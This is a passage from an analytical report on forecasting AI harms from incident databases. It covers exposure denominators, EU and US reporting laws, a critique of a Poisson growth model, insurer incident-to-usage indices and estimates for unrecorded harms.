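Deepfakes have no official reports to check against and no obvious equivalent of miles. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars given to eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They halved each star's value every two years because old tools fall out of use. They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and the long-term trend, and treated any incidents beyond the prediction as excess risk.

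The excess rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of data. The shift remained when the researchers changed the half-life to 6 or 12 months and varied other settings. They take this as evidence that the signal is sound enough to inform a diagnosis. But these checks show only that the result does not depend on the settings, and there are good reasons to doubt that stars track exposure. Starring a project takes almost no effort, one user of a tool can make thousands of fakes, and many people use apps unrelated to those eight projects.

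The choice matters most at the end of the series. When the researchers divided the period more finely, February to September 2025 averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any stretch, yet the excess risk had returned almost to its historical average because the star index had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful or the index had just grown faster than the incident count. They also caution that their phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not true exposure-adjusted risks.

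### Where real denominators exist

Most uses of AI have no agreed denominator, and driverless cars are the main exception. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that crashes and miles driven are both observable, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, places and years. The public figures still have gaps. Waymo announced in July 2025 that it had driven 100 million autonomous miles, and in February 2026 that it had reached 200 million, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not publish regular updates.

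In healthcare, hospitals already track adverse events, but nobody has settled what to divide them by. Santoro describes three candidates: every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose that a hospital records 10 harms in a year. With invented volumes, the rates would be:

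| Denominator | Volume | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 2,000,000 | 5 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 200 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 20,000 | 500 |

If the hospital installed software that produced another 2 million background predictions that no clinician looked at, the first rate would halve, but no patient would be safer. Decisions are a better unit because they are where AI can affect care, but most electronic health records do not flag them. Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. As Santoro points out, even a perfect rate would not show that AI caused the harms. Showing causation would require a comparison with care without AI.

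Hiring has a similar problem. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but no regulator knows how many individual decisions AI influences.

### What mandatory reporting will add

New laws will require some companies to report AI incidents, which should raise the recording probability p for the harms the laws cover. The most extensive is the EU's AI Act. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if somebody has died.

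These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas that the law lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the postponed obligations. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless they change substantially. If the exemption extends to incident reporting, the number of reports will grow for years as new systems replace exempt ones, even if the harm rate stays the same.

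Separate rules already require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but this has not given the authorities a complete picture. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a few frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so we will learn little from them about wrongful arrests or bad medical advice. Mengesha and colleagues say neither law requires public disclosure. However, SB 53 appears to provide for an anonymised annual summary from 2027, which might include a count.

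None of this guarantees a public denominator. Article 73 does not require providers to report how many people used a system, and Mengesha and colleagues mention no such requirement in the American laws. The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, which could generate exposure data, but it does not specify how they should analyse that data. California's rules for driverless cars are more useful to forecasters because they require reports of mileage as well as collisions.

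A forecaster also needs to know what share of incidents gets reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At that level, 1,000 reports imply about 1,100 collisions, and a small error in the percentage barely changes the total. For consumer fraud, older surveys cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that only 4.8% of victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. At that level, 1,000 complaints imply about 21,000 victims, but the total would be about 15,000 if the true share were two percentage points higher and about 36,000 if it were two points lower.

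## Using incident trends as priors in forecasts

Forecasters can use past incident counts as a prior, meaning a starting estimate that they adjust as they learn more. The counts are a fair guide to how many entries a database will gain, a poor guide to how much harm AI will cause, and almost no guide to harms that nobody has recorded yet.

### How many entries will a database gain?

Reporting biases matter less when forecasting how many incidents a database will record, because they affect that number too. If journalists missed most AI harms last year, they will probably miss most of them next year. Last year's count is therefore a reasonable starting point if the database keeps collecting incidents in the same way.

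That still leaves a lot to decide. In February 2026 Good Judgment Open (2026), a public forecasting site, opened a question on how many incidents and hazards AIM would list under healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May. AIM had listed 59 for the same months of 2024 and 103 for those of 2025. Four simple ways of extending the series lead to four different answers:

| Assumption | Forecast | Matching answer on the site | Crowd's probability |
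|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 103 | 75 to 104 | 7% |
| Every month matches May 2025 (32 entries) | 128 | 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| Same increase as the year before (44) | 147 | 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| Same percentage growth (75%) | 180 | 165 or more | 2% |

The probabilities are from the day the question opened, when probably only a few people had answered. They look overconfident. Counts of independent events vary by chance around their average. Under the usual model, the Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of that average. Even a forecaster who knew that the underlying average was 120 should have given about a 17% chance to a count outside 105 to 134. Nobody knew the average, and another year of 75% growth would have put the count in the range that forecasters gave a 2% chance.

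But some of that 75% may not be real growth. The OECD changed AIM's method in November 2024, between the two periods, and has been relabelling older entries since. The 59 could come from the old method, the new one or a mixture of both.

The OECD's AIM healthcare category includes a November 2026 entry, classed as a hazard, about Bulgaria's ombudsman, who had criticised a proposed law that would let software trigger reviews of disability decisions. Entries like this depend more on politics and the news than on what happens to patients.

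The rate at which AIM adds entries can change quickly even without an announced change of method. Judging by the OECD's running total, AIM gained about 25 entries a day from mid-May to 10 July 2026. The rate then fell to 21 a day and later rose to 30. At 21 a day, AIM would have gained about 506 entries in the 24 days after 12 November, give or take 45 by chance. It gained 725, so something other than chance must have raised the rate, such as a change in the amount of AI news or in the progress of the relabelling.

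A forecaster may do better to predict the volume of AI news before predicting the number of incidents. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation by the team behind AIM, shows the number of incidents rising while their share of all AI-related events stays stable. AIM's front page describes that share as falling. If the share changes slowly, most of the growth in entries comes from growth in AI news.

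### The forecast of a 6- to 11-fold rise

A statistical model that began at a forecasting hackathon projected 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. It was fitted to the AIID's yearly totals.

The core of the model is a Poisson regression with a break in 2021, when the counts began to rise faster. Without its refinements, it looks like this:

log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × (years since 2021)

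The equation models the logarithm of the expected count, so each additional year multiplies that count by a fixed factor. The last term is zero until 2021 and then allows the factor to change. The model was fitted with more weight on recent years. Many simulated futures, with different growth rates and different amounts of chance variation, gave a median of 1,902 incidents for 2030 and a 90% interval from about 1,250 to 2,500.

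The projected totals of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents by 2030 imply slower growth than the AIID's 55% rise from 2024 to 2025. Reaching them from Stanford HAI's 2025 count of 362 would take growth of 28% to 47% a year. The forecast's 6- to 11-fold increase over five years works out to 43% to 62% a year, a range that includes 55%, but those multiples use a base of 215. The forecast gives 215 as the figure for 2025, although its own results list 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median estimate for 2025.

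The model was also tested by predicting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. Its forecasts were too low by 7, 29 and 11 incidents. A simple baseline that extended the recent average was off by about 3, 21 and 55. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model did better on average only because it was much closer in 2024. These were all one-year forecasts, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the model will be for 2030. The width of the intervals was then set to cover all three years, which is weak evidence that they are wide enough, because intervals that miss 30% of the time would still cover three years in a row about a third of the time.

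The model's assumptions are a bigger problem. A rule stops the forecast from falling, and nothing makes growth level off once most people use AI. The model also assumes that reporting remains as intense as before, although its creators note that one person compiled half of the AIID's reports. The median forecast for 2030 works out to more than five new incidents a day, whereas the AIID's editors added about 1.6 a day between February and mid-November 2026. They would need a much larger team or more automation to keep up. If they let language models do the editing, as the OECD does, the count could pass 2,500 well before 2030 without any increase in harm.

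Recent growth is still a sensible starting point for forecasting next year's incident count. By 2030, decisions about how to run the database could easily matter more to the count than the fitted growth trend.

### How much harm will there be?

To forecast harm, it is not enough to extend the count. The forecaster also has to work out how much of its past growth came from exposure (E), the harm rate (h) and the recording probability (p). For the AIID's 55% rise, the identity gives:

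change in h = 1.55 / (change in E × change in p)

Nobody has measured the change in E or p across all the uses of AI that the AIID covers, so the following are only scenarios:

| Exposure | Recording probability | Number of harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | Up 55% | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up 30% | Up 19% | Down 40% |
| Doubled | Down 30% | Up 121% | Up 11% |
| Up 20% | Unchanged | Up 55% | Up 29% |

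The same rise in records is compatible with AI becoming much safer per use or noticeably more dangerous.

Chance adds comparatively little uncertainty. A Poisson count of 362 has a standard deviation of 19, which gives a 95% margin of about ±37, or 10%. Because the 2024 count is also subject to chance, the underlying growth could be from about 32% to 83%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks exposure doubled and p stayed the same, but can estimate each change only to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the harm rate could have fallen by 57% or risen by 41%. Eliminating chance would barely narrow this range, to between a 56% fall and a 38% rise. Mengesha and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, classifying a trend only if it is at least as large as the uncertainty around it, and the 22% fall here is far too small.

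### Incident indices for insurers

Insurers have to put a price on AI risk, so they cannot simply leave the harm rate open. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to find out whether incidents involving frontier AI were growing faster or slower than its use. They built two indices, both set to 1 in 2023:

- **Incidents:** the average of four series, namely AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts.
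- **Usage:** the average of five series, namely ChatGPT users, Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two of the series.

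Incident rates may be falling, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which figures are compared. AIID incidents per dollar of company spending fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison in which both figures come from the same company, fell by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. An insurer who relied on the 91% figure would charge far less than one who relied on the 12.5% figure.

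The incident index also mixes harms with attempts that the companies stopped. A company that spends more on catching misuse will ban more accounts, even if its model is no more harmful. The AIID series may be biased the other way. Trout and colleagues suspect that the database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine. If so, the true ratio fell by less than the recorded one. They call their conclusion directional, not definitive, and recommend that insurers base premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI.

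### How likely is a harm that nobody has recorded?

Suppose that n comparable trials have passed without a certain kind of harm. If each trial has a probability q of causing it, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound:

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 model releases without the harm, the upper bound is about 3% per release. A forecaster also needs a best estimate, and a common choice is Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2), which gives about 1%. Laplace's rule assumes every value of q was equally plausible before the trials began.

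The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. By Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one case in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). Here are two descriptions of the same invented history:

| Unit | Past trials without the harm | Trials next year | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 100 | 40 | 28% |
| Conversations | 1 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 60% |

The second estimate is higher because usage is growing faster than the number of releases. Conversations would be the better unit if each carried a small, independent risk, but a defect in a model can affect all of its users at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A trillion conversations with a few models may therefore provide much less evidence than a trillion independent trials.

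The harm may also have happened without reaching a database. If a database records only a share p of cases, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × p), so a recording probability of 10% raises it from 3% to 30% in the example. Abraham and colleagues stress that a period with no records is not evidence that no incidents occurred. In California, companies reported collisions in all 46 months for which the AIID had no driverless-car incidents.

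Past trials also aren't comparable if the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. A year without harm from older agents is therefore weak evidence about what newer ones might do.

Rare, very large losses make the problem worse. If 999 in 1,000 incidents cost $10,000 and the other one costs $100 million, the average is about $110,000. But an insurer that has seen 500 incidents has a 61% chance of having seen only $10,000 losses, in which case it would estimate the average at $10,000. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search feature had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

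Forecasting may still be possible without past losses. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers priced nuclear power accurately by the 1970s with very little loss data. For AI agents, they propose supplementing claims data with the results of realistic tests. That seems more promising than extrapolating from zero losses, but it works only for harms that somebody has thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists forecasting new kinds of failure as an unsolved problem.

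### Is it worth forecasting from incident data?

Sidhu and colleagues note that forecasters already use incident data in epidemiology, aviation, shipping and cybersecurity, although the practice is still new in AI. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, urged experts to build "nowcasting measures", which he described as possible but "super hard". He was more optimistic about estimating harm and exposure separately, as Mengesha and colleagues do, and thought this could work at great scale.

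Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk professionals, and 95% said they would use such estimates if the methods were sound.

The case against using incident counts is that people will read them as a measure of danger whatever the caveats. Abraham and colleagues expect incident reports to convince people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is merely becoming more common, unless researchers put immense effort into adding context. In their example from 2026, a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

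The two sides are closer than they seem. McGregor co-wrote both papers, and nobody in this debate defends raw counts as a measure of risk. They disagree about whether researchers can estimate exposure and reporting well enough to correct the counts. For driverless cars, researchers probably can, at least roughly. For most other uses of AI, the evidence so far supports at most a tentative conclusion about the direction of the trend.

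### A procedure for setting a prior

1. **Define the outcome.** Decide whether the forecast is about database entries, actual harms or the first case of a new harm. For entries, also fix the date on which to read the total, because databases keep adding older incidents.
2. **For entries, extend a consistent series.** Use counts from a single method and correct recent months for reporting delays. No growth and a repeat of last year's growth make a reasonable central range. For AIID incidents dated 2026, that would be about 360 to 560. Leave some probability, perhaps 20%, for results outside it.
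3. **For harms, start with exposure.** Multiply it by a harm rate from mandatory reports, surveys or company data. If the only source is an incident database, treat its count as a minimum and try several values of p.
4. **For a harm with no recorded cases, try more than one unit.** Calculate the chance with each, allow for unrecorded cases, then adjust for changes in the technology using tests and expert judgement.
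5. **Estimate severity separately.** A forecast of how many incidents will happen says little about total losses if a few cases could dominate them.
6. **Be willing to give no estimate.** If the plausible range is too wide, abstain, as Mengesha and colleagues do. A forecaster who has to give a number anyway should label it as a judgement, not a base rate.
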